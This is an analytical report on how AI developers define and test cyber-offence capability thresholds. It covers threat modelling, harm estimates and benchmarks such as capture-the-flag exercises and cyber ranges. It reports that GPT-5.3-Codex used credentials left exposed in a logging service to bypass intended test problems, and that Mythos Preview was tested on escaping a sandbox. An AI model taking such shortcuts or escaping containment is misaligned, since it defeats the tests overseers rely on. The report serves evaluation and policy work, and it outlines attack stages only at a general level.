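Anthropic's cyber wording always worked differently from its thresholds for weapons and automated AI research. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model that passed an ordinary capability threshold only if the model had a defined set of protections, called ASL-3 or higher. The policy put cyber operations on a separate list of abilities that called for investigation. If a model reached the level described there, Anthropic had to study the danger and decide what safeguards were needed, but it had not committed to any particular safeguards.

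Anthropic attached no duties to its text on cyber capabilities because the same abilities can serve both attack and defence. It thought that by the time a model had them, their value to defenders might have made a stricter standard unnecessary. That uncertainty was reasonable in 2025. However, the Forum's table lists Anthropic's text beside text from companies that did attach duties, and a reader of the table alone would assume that Anthropic's had the same effect.

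Anthropic then removed the text, most likely in its February 2026 rewrite of the policy, since its list of changes since that rewrite does not mention the removal. In the same rewrite, the company ended its unilateral promise to pause. The policy's remaining thresholds are two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research.

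Anthropic still assesses cyber risk in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to satisfy California's Senate Bill 53. The framework sorts models into tiers for several dangers, including cyber offence. Anthropic's voluntary policy, which contains the company's own view of best practice, has no cyber threshold. This arrangement is odd but not necessarily weaker, because California law obliges the company to follow the framework.

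The omission is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's advice to legislators. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company's proposed law lists the large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities as one of four catastrophic risks. Anthropic cited its own Mythos Preview model as evidence, since it had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser. A partial explanation is that the Responsible Scaling Policy reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A wave of break-ins could be very expensive without reaching that level. On that reading, however, Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for two different levels of damage, and its proposed law would use the lower one.

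OpenAI also has two documents. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian law and the EU's code of practice, but it kept the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the older document may define catastrophic risk differently. Readers looking for a company's cyber threshold may now have to check which document a statement refers to.

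### One model against six definitions

A hypothetical model is good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities but poor at moving through a network. A professional security researcher gives it the source code of a popular web browser, suggests which parts to examine, and discards its false leads. In an afternoon, the model finds a zero-day and writes a reliable exploit for it, which would have taken the researcher a month alone. When testers tell the same model to reach the main server on a simulated hardened network, it gets into one computer and stops. Nobody has yet tested it with a less skilled user.

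The model clearly falls short of both OpenAI's Critical level and Meta's first outcome, the automated compromise of a well-protected company network, because the researcher intervened throughout and the model failed on the network.

The model would probably have met the cyber threshold in Anthropic's 2025 wording, which covered enhancing sophisticated attacks as well as automating them, did not restrict who received the help, and gave zero-day exploit chains as an example. Doing a month's work in an afternoon is probably significant, even if one exploit is not a chain. Meeting the threshold would have led to an investigation. Anthropic's present policy has no cyber threshold.

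Amazon's threshold concerns what a person with undergraduate-level knowledge could do, so the professional's results don't count and the company would have to run another trial. Such a person may get no help from the model if only an expert can recognise its false leads. Without results from less skilled users, it is also unclear whether the model reaches Microsoft's High level, which concerns attackers of low to medium skill.

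On one reading, Microsoft's text allows a model to reach the Critical level without reaching High, though Microsoft seems unlikely to have intended this. One of the two routes to Critical applies when a model enables a well-resourced expert to carry out "novel and effective strategies" against hardened targets. If a model gave such an expert a new browser exploit every afternoon, the expert could get into many hardened organisations, because their staff use browsers. That would make the model Critical, even though it may not be High. On a stricter reading, the model supplied only the flaw and the expert supplied the strategy, so the model has not crossed the threshold.

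Whether the model meets OpenAI's High level or Meta's second outcome depends on what "automated" means, since both refer to automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The model did nearly all the work, but a person directed it and checked its output. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 text, objected to the word because AI might greatly help human hackers before it automates anything. OpenAI's sentence offers some guidance by first mentioning the removal of bottlenecks to scaling. If expert time is the bottleneck and one expert can now do the work of twenty, that bottleneck has been greatly reduced, even if it has not been removed.

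Meta also asks whether the model "uniquely" enables the outcome. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes three risk levels. A model that gives no significant uplift is a moderate risk, and Meta may release it. A model that gives significant uplift without uniquely enabling a catastrophe is a high risk, and Meta does not release it. If a model does uniquely enable one, Meta stops developing it. Experts could find browser flaws before this model existed, only more slowly, so Meta would most likely rate it high risk. But the outcome Meta describes also requires the attacker to exploit the flaw before defenders find and patch it, which depends partly on whether the browser's maker has the model too.

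No one can apply Google DeepMind's threshold directly to any of these results. Someone would first have to estimate how many experts would misuse the model, how often, and how much they would harm their victims, then decide whether the additional harm is "severe". Two careful people could watch the same tests and produce estimates of that harm that differ by a factor of a hundred.

If each company followed its own framework, Meta might hold back a model, OpenAI might release the same model with safeguards, and Amazon might send it for more tests.

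On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them to take control of the underlying computer. It had done something similar in a hardened operating system, going from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. This evidence bears on the first of OpenAI's two routes to Critical, which concerns zero-day exploits. Either route is sufficient, so Astra did not also need to meet the second, which concerns an end-to-end attack on a hardened target.

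OpenAI's wording is the most concrete of the six, but the company still had to interpret it. The first route requires exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems", and the announcement describes two systems in detail, a browser and an operating system. That route also excludes human intervention, but OpenAI explained it to the public as working "without a person guiding each step", which is a looser condition. The researcher in the invented example intervened but did not guide each step, so that model would be much closer to Critical under the looser condition. The looser reading helped OpenAI err on the side of caution with Astra, but a company in more of a hurry could have used the stricter one.

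### Expert attackers, and small gains for many

Most frameworks focus on unskilled attackers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they generally have no thresholds for highly skilled and well-resourced attackers, even though these may be able to do the most harm. Such attackers are called advanced persistent threats, and many work for states. Of the texts above, only Microsoft's Critical level mentions an expert.

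There are reasons to omit a threshold for experts. Experts gain less from a model's explanations because they already know most of what it explains. Some governments also hold back from the most destructive attacks for fear of retaliation or out of respect for international norms. A threshold for experts would be awkward to apply, since a company would cross it each time it built a better tool for professional defenders.

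The first of these reasons made sense when models mainly supplied knowledge, but it is much weaker now. A model that does the work itself saves an expert weeks on each flaw, and the expert, unlike a novice, knows which flaws are useful and how to exploit them without being noticed. A threshold based only on help to novices would not cover this. OpenAI's High level is better here because it applies when a model removes a bottleneck, whether the attacker is a novice or an expert.

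Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons shows that a threshold for skilled attackers can be written. It describes a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs. A model crosses it if the team can use the model in place of a specialist of whom only a few hundred exist. The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023. The wording specifies an attacker, a task, a scarce resource and a baseline. A cyber version might cover a model that could help a competent security team build a full exploit chain against a current phone, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of the few people who can. Companies could test for that without having to interpret an adjective.

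Novices raise a different problem because their gains add up. The Forum leaves open whether uplift should mean enabling one attacker to cause a disaster or making a whole population of attackers slightly more effective. The two can produce equal expected losses. If a model adds one percentage point to the chance of a single attack that would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $100 million. If it lets 20,000 petty criminals each steal an extra $5,000, the loss is also $100 million, and much more certain. The first case looks like the kind a cyber threshold is meant to cover, whereas in the second no individual has received "significant" uplift and no hardened target has been breached.

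Meta's fraud outcome would cover the second case if the losses were large enough. Google DeepMind's wording could also cover it if the company adds up small harms when judging severity. The other texts mostly describe what one attacker or one model can do.

According to the commentary on OpenAI's text, when a company runs a model on its own servers, misuse will probably start small, and the company will notice it and can restrict or withdraw the model before the damage grows. This argument is fairly persuasive for clumsy criminals who send thousands of similar requests. It is weaker for a state's hackers, who might need the model for only one exploit and would disguise the request as ordinary security research. It fails once anyone can download the model, because the developer can no longer see misuse or withdraw the model.

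## How a threshold is derived from an estimate of harm

A company can put a number on a phrase like "significant uplift" by working backwards from harm. It decides how much extra damage would be too much, works out how attackers would cause it, and estimates how capable a model would have to be to help them. Security specialists call the second step threat modelling, and several frontier developers do it. But their published cyber thresholds rarely include a probability, so most attempts at the whole calculation have come from outside researchers.

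### Threat modelling

A threat model starts with a particular attacker, target and harm, because an AI model that helps a teenager steal passwords may be no use to a spy. The Frontier Model Forum suggests starting from the worst plausible outcomes and studying past disasters such as NotPetya, malware that spread through companies around the world in 2017. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), written mainly at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, starts more broadly. It combines five grades of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies, with types of target and methods of attack. It then drops unrealistic combinations, favours those with a history of real attacks, and keeps nine, including ransomware against a small business, sabotage of a large infrastructure site and espionage by a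 state.

The next step is to divide the attack into stages. Many modellers use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting in, gaining higher permissions and moving between computers. Suppose an extortion group wants to shut down the water company from the earlier example. In this invented version the attack has four stages, and each percentage is the chance that a group which has got that far will get through:

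- getting into an office computer: 20 per cent
- gaining administrator rights: 50 per cent
- crossing from the office network to the one that runs the pumps: 2 per cent
- staying undetected long enough to do damage: 50 per cent

The group has to pass all four, so its overall chance is the product, 0.1 per cent.

The crossing is the bottleneck because it stops most attackers. Making the first stage certain to succeed would raise the group's overall chance of success fivefold, and making the second certain would double it. Making the crossing certain would raise it fiftyfold. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives lateral movement, or spreading from one part of a system to others, as an example of a bottleneck. The Forum advises developers to find these stages and concentrate their safeguards there.

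The last step is to estimate how far the model removes the obstacle. This is harder when there is more than one route through a stage. If a phishing email works 12 per cent of the time and an unpatched flaw 9 per cent, a group that tries both gets in about 20 per cent of the time. A model could raise that figure by helping with either.

Watching only the bottleneck would also be a mistake, because a model that improved the group's odds by about a third at every stage would triple the group's overall chance of success without any single stage looking alarming. Such broad improvement is realistic, since a model that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Most current risk models nevertheless treat their inputs as independent, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts.

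### From a tolerable loss to a level of ability

To connect the group's chance of success to harm, modellers use some version of this formula:

*expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts by each × chance of success × loss per success*

Suppose 200 groups each attack a water company five times a year, 0.1 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $50 million. On average, one of the 1,000 attempts succeeds each year, so the expected annual loss is $50 million.

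If society will tolerate $100 million of additional loss from a new model, the total can rise to $150 million, or three successes a year, which means a success rate of 0.3 per cent for the groups. If the model helps only with the crossing between networks, the success rate at that step would have to rise from 2 per cent to 6 per cent to reach that total. The 6 per cent rate is a capability threshold that testers could look for on a simulated network. Testing the overall rate directly would be impractical, because it would take about a thousand complete attacks to see three successes instead of one.

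The same limit on harm gives very different thresholds when the other inputs change:

| What is different | Success rate at which the added loss reaches $100 million |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% |
| 400 groups were already attacking | 0.2% |
| The model attracts 200 new groups | 0.15% |
| A success costs $25 million on average | 0.5% |
| The model triples each group's attempts | 0.1%, the rate without the model |
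| Only 10 of the 200 groups can get the model | 4.1% for those 10 |

With 400 groups, each increase in the success rate does twice as much damage, so the tolerable increase halves from 0.2 percentage points to 0.1. The threshold therefore depends on the number of criminal groups, which a developer cannot learn by testing its model. If that number doubles after the developer sets its threshold, the threshold is too lax even though the model has not changed.

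Tripled attempts are harder for capability thresholds to capture. The model lets each group attack more often, which uses up the whole $100 million even though no attack is more likely to succeed. A test of whether the model can do something difficult would miss this.

The last row shows how much access matters. If safeguards keep the model from all but ten groups, those groups could succeed more than 13 times as often as in the basic case before the added loss reached the limit. A threshold based on harm therefore depends on how the model is released and to whom.

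These inputs are also all uncertain at once. If the number of groups, the attempts per group and the loss per success could each be half or double the estimate, the threshold could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 1.7 per cent. A company that published 0.3 per cent without that range would make its estimate look much more precise than it was.

The formula also gives the same result for one rare disaster and many small thefts if their expected losses are equal, but a government would probably treat them differently. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed a given amount.

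### The Bayesian-network proposal

Another weakness of the formula is that its inputs affect one another. Better email filters, for instance, lower the chance of success, which may discourage some groups and lead others to send more emails. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) proposed handling this with Bayesian networks. The paper comes from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jackson and Raman are also the first two names on the workshop paper.

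A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain factors and how they influence each other. Each node represents one factor, such as the quality of AI-written phishing emails, and has a few possible states. Arrows run from each node to the nodes it affects. Each node also has a table of the probability of each of its states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. In a network for a cyber threshold, the last node might have the states "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", and the company would act when the probability of "intolerable" became too high. Someone would still have to decide what "too high" means, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society that can't be settled with statistics.

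The probabilities would come from records of past attacks, academic studies, tests of models and expert judgement. Where data are scarce, experts supply a starting estimate, and the modeller treats it as if it came from a certain number of real cases. A confident expert's estimate might count as 100 cases and an unsure expert's as five, so new evidence would change the unsure expert's estimate much faster.

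A case study of phishing covers how AI affects the realism and volume of messages, the choice of victims and the automation of attacks, as well as defences such as filters and staff training. In one experiment it cites, an automated system that researched its targets and wrote to them got 54 per cent to click, as many as human experts did. Traditional phishing messages got 12 per cent. In the same experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97 per cent of phishing emails with no false alarms.

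A small network with partly invented numbers shows how such evidence would fit together. Suppose 20 per cent of phishing emails are of expert quality, filters let through 20 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the ordinary ones, and recipients click at the rates found in the experiment. About 3.1 per cent of all phishing emails sent then lead to a click. If a new model raises the share of expert-quality emails to 60 per cent, the figure rises to 7 per cent. The network can also be used to reason from a click back to the email. In the original case, if all we know is that an employee clicked, there is a 69 per cent chance that the email was of expert quality.

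For real phishing, Jackson and colleagues produced a list of possible nodes, the types of evidence that could inform them, and an illustrative diagram that ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email. They did not calculate a probability that AI-assisted phishing has become intolerable. They found plenty of information but no standard method for turning a model's test results into probabilities. They acknowledge that their sample threshold, which concerns AI changing attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond, has some of the vagueness they criticise in company thresholds.

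Phishing was a sensible place to start because it is common and well studied. Even there, the baseline is hard to establish. An industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, but the totals do not separate out the part due to AI. Company thresholds usually concern zero-day attacks against hardened networks, for which there is much less data. Berkeley's group thinks that companies concentrate too much on such unlikely attacks. Even if that is right, it is unclear whether the group's method would work for the thresholds that companies actually have.

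In a larger network, a node with five others pointing to it, each with four states, needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, and experts would have to supply most of them. A standard network also cannot contain a loop, so it cannot easily represent attackers and filters adapting to each other.

### Models that produced figures

Murray and colleagues had filled in a set of networks a month earlier. For each of their nine attacks, they estimated what the four factors in the formula would be in a world without useful AI. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted use of models that could solve progressively harder hacking problems.

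The researchers approached 43 security specialists and asked the nine who agreed to take part about one attack, ransomware against a small business. For each factor and level of ability, the specialists gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. They discussed their reasons and then estimated again. A full set took about 50 estimates per person, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts to produce estimates for the other eight attacks. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them to give a spread of possible losses.

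In seven of the nine cases, the expected loss was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. The loss from phishing by amateurs rose most. No one factor explained the increases across all the attacks, so a threshold based only on the chance of success would miss much of the harm. The expected loss fell for espionage by states and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average. The effect of the narrower ranges is an artifact of the method and isn't evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

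Human specialists and Claude both estimated the risk from one ransomware attack. They agreed fairly well on probabilities, with Claude within 6 per cent of the human figures on average, but Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these differences multiply, the specialists' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times Claude's. A threshold derived from one set of answers could therefore be far stricter than one derived from the other. For the other eight of the nine attacks, only Claude's answers exist. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

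The experts' estimates have also become dated. They link risk to scores on two sets of hacking problems, and by July 2026 the best models scored about 93 per cent on one of them, Cybench. In 2025 the experts were forecasting the risk from a model that could solve every problem in that set, and the best models are now close to doing so. Cybench scores are therefore of little use for estimating the risk from stronger models.

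In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the harm a whole model could cause, in dollars. They started with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divided it among ten kinds of attack. For stolen passwords, they assumed 80 million attempts, a 10 per cent success rate and a loss of $10,000 per successful attempt, which comes to $80 billion a year. They then estimated how a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would change the number of attempts and the success rates if any customer could use it.

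The estimated additional loss was $67.9 billion a year. About 73 per cent of it came from low-skilled crime such as phishing and simple malware, not from the sophisticated attacks that most thresholds describe. The calculation leaves out defenders' use of AI, which could offset much of the loss from low-skilled crime. If it offset all of that loss, about $18 billion a year would remain.

Anterola and colleagues compared their total for a year's harm with $1 billion, a figure from California's definition of a catastrophic risk. To keep the harm below that figure, a developer would have to limit attackers to about 1.5 per cent of the effective access they would have with a public release. They say the comparison is loose because the Californian figure is for a single incident, while their total covers a year of mostly small ones.

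The inputs do not justify such a precise total. The team chose its own values for the success rates, the increases due to AI and the effects of restricted access, and adjusted the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that they added up to $500 billion. No one could confirm the result from worldwide losses, because the uncertainty in the baseline is about 13 times as large as the predicted increase.

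The paper's proposed threshold would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards once a model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which no model had done before 2026. The paper does not use its dollar figures to set this threshold, and would keep it even if its harm estimates changed. That is probably prudent, but it means the paper's most detailed calculation shows why a threshold matters but does not determine where it should be set.

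### Whether the numbers give false precision

The main objection to all these models is that they make guesses look like measurements. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that more detailed models would give a false sense of accuracy, because small changes in poorly supported inputs can change the result greatly. Nobody can check the results either without the kind of records that aviation regulators have, and such records would exist only after the catastrophic AI-assisted attacks that the models are meant to help prevent.

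Supporters reply that other industries also rely on expert judgement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. The comparison is limited because nuclear engineers can observe how often pumps and valves fail, while the experts in these studies had little chance to learn whether earlier guesses about AI and crime were right.

Thresholds written in words depend on the same guesses as numerical ones but leave them unstated. Suppose a company finds that its model raises the success rate for crossing into the pump network from 2 per cent to 5 per cent, and decides that this is not "significant". With 200 criminal groups, the added loss would be $75 million, which is within the $100 million limit. With 400 groups, it would be $150 million. Whether the decision is right depends on the number of groups, so the company has in effect made an assumption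 about that number, even if nobody stated it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) defends similar calculations as a way to make implicit assumptions explicit, not as a complete model of safety.

This reply shows that adjectives are no safer than numbers, but the numbers may still be inaccurate. A company that wants to release a model could choose inputs that favor release, and the result might impress a board or a regulator more than a vague sentence would. Unlike a vague sentence, however, the estimate has inputs that an outsider can challenge, but only if the company publishes them or at least shows them to someone independent. If the company assumed 100 groups and the police know of 300, the police can then say so.

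A threshold can also include a number that nobody derived from an estimate of harm. Magic, a small AI developer, set one of its thresholds at a tenfold fall in the cost of finding zero-days, and an early OpenAI framework suggested a doubling of attackers' productivity. Both are easier to test than a threshold that only says "significant", but without an estimate of how many attackers would benefit, nobody can say whether tenfold is too strict or too lax.

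The estimates seem most useful when the decision would be the same anywhere in the plausible range. Anterola and colleagues' conclusion about public release holds whether cybercrime costs $100 billion or $1 trillion a year, though they did not vary every other assumption as widely. Their conclusion about release to vetted customers changes within that range, so it should not be used to make decisions yet. Several imperfect models can also give different total losses but the same result for which safeguard would help most, and the workshop's participants thought such agreement might matter more than accuracy.

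Setting a threshold demands more of these risk models than ranking safeguards does, because they cover only some of the ways to cause harm. The workshop paper describes many of them as lower bounds for this reason, but a safety limit needs something closer to an upper bound. In the water example, if unmodelled attacks accounted for half of the harm from the new AI model, only $50 million of the $100 million would be left for attacks on water companies, and the threshold would fall from 0.3 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

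## How models are tested against a cyber threshold

To find out whether a model crosses a cyber threshold, testers use substitutes for real attacks, from exam questions to simulated networks, because they can't let it attack a real target such as a water company. They then have to judge how far the results carry over to real attacks. The strongest models now get nearly full marks on many of the older tests, so developers increasingly have experts watch a model attack real software in a laboratory.

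### Six kinds of test

Tests of cybersecurity knowledge are the easiest to run. Testers might ask which of four settings leaves a database open to strangers, and a computer marks the answer. Any laboratory can repeat the test and compare models. But a high score is weak evidence of danger, because a model that can describe an attack may be unable to carry it out. Low scores are more useful, since a model that doesn't know the basics is unlikely to be able to carry out an attack.

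In a **capture-the-flag exercise**, testers hide a piece of text, the "flag", on a computer with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. People compete at the same puzzles, which gives testers a rough scale of difficulty. However, the Frontier Model Forum points out that testers tell the model exactly what to look for, while a real intruder works under much more ambiguous conditions. Each puzzle also covers only a few skills.

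Vulnerability benchmarks use flaws that people have already found in real software, and testers vary how much information they give the model. In CyberGym, the model gets a description of a flaw and has to make the program crash. In ExploitGym, it also gets a way to cause the crash and has to turn it into an exploit that runs an attacker's code. OpenAI runs CVE-Bench, a set of flawed web applications, without giving the model a description of the flaw or the source code. Most of these benchmarks measure exploitation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve.

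A **cyber range** is a simulated network in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes one called "The Last Ones" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over, and the Institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Testers can count the steps a model completes, so they can see progress before any model finishes the whole attack.

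In expert red-teaming, security professionals probe the model themselves or supervise it while it attacks real software. They can notice abilities that nobody wrote a test for. The results depend heavily on who the experts are and how much they help the model, and another laboratory would struggle to reproduce those results.

Only controlled trials measure uplift directly. Researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary tools such as search engines, and compare the groups' results. In the trial imagined earlier, researchers would need about 370 participants in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise in success rate from 2 to 6 per cent. The need for so many participants may be why such trials are rare. OpenAI and Anthropic reported none among the cyber results for the two models discussed below, although Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds are about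 what a person can do with a model's help.

### Why scores mislead

Tests can make a model look weaker than it is. One cause is poor **elicitation**, the use of tools, prompts and training to bring out a model's full ability. When Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the model sometimes gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, and the testers had to get it going again. Scores can also be too low if testers limit how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) the model can use. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at its ranges, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might have got further.

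Testers also count successes in different ways. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that on the company's own cyber range, a model gets 16 tries at each scenario and passes if it succeeds once. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each try would pass 56 per cent of the time. This measure is reasonable if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but in a real company the failed tries might alert someone.

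Most cyber ranges have no defenders to alert. In April 2026 the UK ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the AI Security Institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. This is a gap in the testing because many thresholds mention hardened targets. There is some evidence that defences make a difference. GPT-5.3-Codex failed one OpenAI scenario in which the system temporarily locks out a model that sets off too many alarms.

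A model can also look stronger than it is because it saw the answers during training, which researchers call **contamination**. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from ExploitBench, the test of writing exploits on which Astra scored 100 per cent. Testers gave Astra a flaw from 2023 and its patch. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, but then recalled another from 2024 and used it to take control of the program. Memory explains only part of Astra's ability, because it still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on OpenAI's replacement test, which contains only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

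**Saturation** means that models score so close to the maximum that a test can no longer separate them. That maximum can be below 100 per cent. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that an attacker could use only 60 to 70 per cent of its flaws to run code, so a model scoring 60 per cent might be close to the maximum. Epoch found that about 5 per cent of the descriptions in CyberGym were too vague to identify the flaw.

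### OpenAI's first "High" model

No single test measures everything in a threshold such as OpenAI's High level, which includes both carrying out end-to-end attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence but acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

OpenAI worked backwards from past attacks that had done severe harm and concluded that the attackers had needed three skills every time: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack at scale or avoid notice. It chose one test for each skill and set a pass mark for each. In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, OpenAI had judged an earlier model to be below High but expected another to cross the threshold "in the near future".

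GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built mainly for programming, passed all three tests, and on 5 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would treat the model as High, without claiming to have shown that it was. If a model fails any of the tests, OpenAI can rule out High. Passing all three doesn't settle the question, because the puzzles follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks are tidier and less well guarded than real ones. OpenAI therefore called good results on all three "necessary but not sufficient". As a precaution, however, it treats a model as High when it cannot rule High out, so in practice a model that passes all three tests gets the safeguards.

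Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-5.3-Codex on X as the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's announcement, however, said that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. Anyone who read only Altman's post would have thought that OpenAI had confirmed this through testing, when it had only been unable to rule it out.

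The results were less decisive than the change of label suggests:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex (not High) | GPT-5.3-Codex (treated as High) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag puzzles | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI's cyber range | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to meet the High threshold, and it used CVE-Bench to test consistency. Each model tried 34 problems three times, so a gap of three percentage points is about three successes out of 102 attempts. The cyber range results show a clearer improvement, although a newer model can score lower there than an older one. GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight scenarios, one fewer than the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

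In two cyber range scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex found passwords or keys in a logging service that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used them to bypass the intended problem. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model solved one scenario without the shortcut and failed the other. Whether such a shortcut should count as a pass is debatable. OpenAI considered it realistic behaviour for an attacker, which it is, but it meant the test measured a different skill from the one intended.

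Irregular's outside tests had more mixed results. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts at simulated network attacks, up from 68 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex. It did slightly worse than two older models at finding and exploiting flaws, though Irregular had run those models with different tools. It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attacks in which a model has to plan, make choices and recover from setbacks. If OpenAI had used CyScenarioBench as its test of whether a model can carry out a whole attack, GPT-5.3-Codex would probably have stayed below High.

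### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview instead of releasing it generally, because the model had found zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers during testing. It had done so with little human direction, and had often written working exploits for them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold by then, and the company stated that its decision not to release the model generally did not stem from that policy.

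Anthropic relied on real software partly because the standard tests were too easy for Mythos Preview. The model solved each of the 35 Cybench puzzles that Anthropic used in all ten attempts. On CyberGym it scored 83 per cent, against 67 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then. Anthropic later wrote that no public test of exploitation had been hard enough when it released Mythos Preview. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared soon afterwards.

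One of Anthropic's tests shows that a model's overall score can depend heavily on a few flaws in the software it attacks. Testers gave the model a collection of crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn one into an exploit. They had removed some of the browser's protections, including the sandbox, which normally keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer. According to *Firefox 147*, a web page that summarises the system card's charts, Mythos Preview had at least partial success in 84 per cent of trials and Opus 4.6 in 15.2 per cent. But nearly all the successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those, Mythos Preview still made some progress in 85.2 per cent of trials, but took full control in only 4.4 per cent. The 250 trials in the original test had mostly measured whether the model could exploit those two flaws, which Mythos Preview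 could do very reliably and Opus 4.6 could not.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on whole attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level puzzles; before April 2025, no model could solve any of them. It did not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial machinery, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The result therefore doesn't show whether it could have attacked the machinery.

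These figures soon changed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reported that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the difference between three successes and two could easily be due to chance. For a threshold, the important result is that the model can complete the test at all.

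Anthropic concluded from outside testing that Mythos Preview could, on its own, attack at least small company networks that had weak security and nobody monitoring them. The model failed to find any new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox. On that evidence alone, a company using OpenAI's wording might have doubted whether the model could defeat "reasonably hardened" targets. The zero-days in browsers and operating systems were a much stronger reason for concern.

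### How big the jump was

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate questions. For exploitation, it combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they relied on nearly saturated tests, or on results for an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

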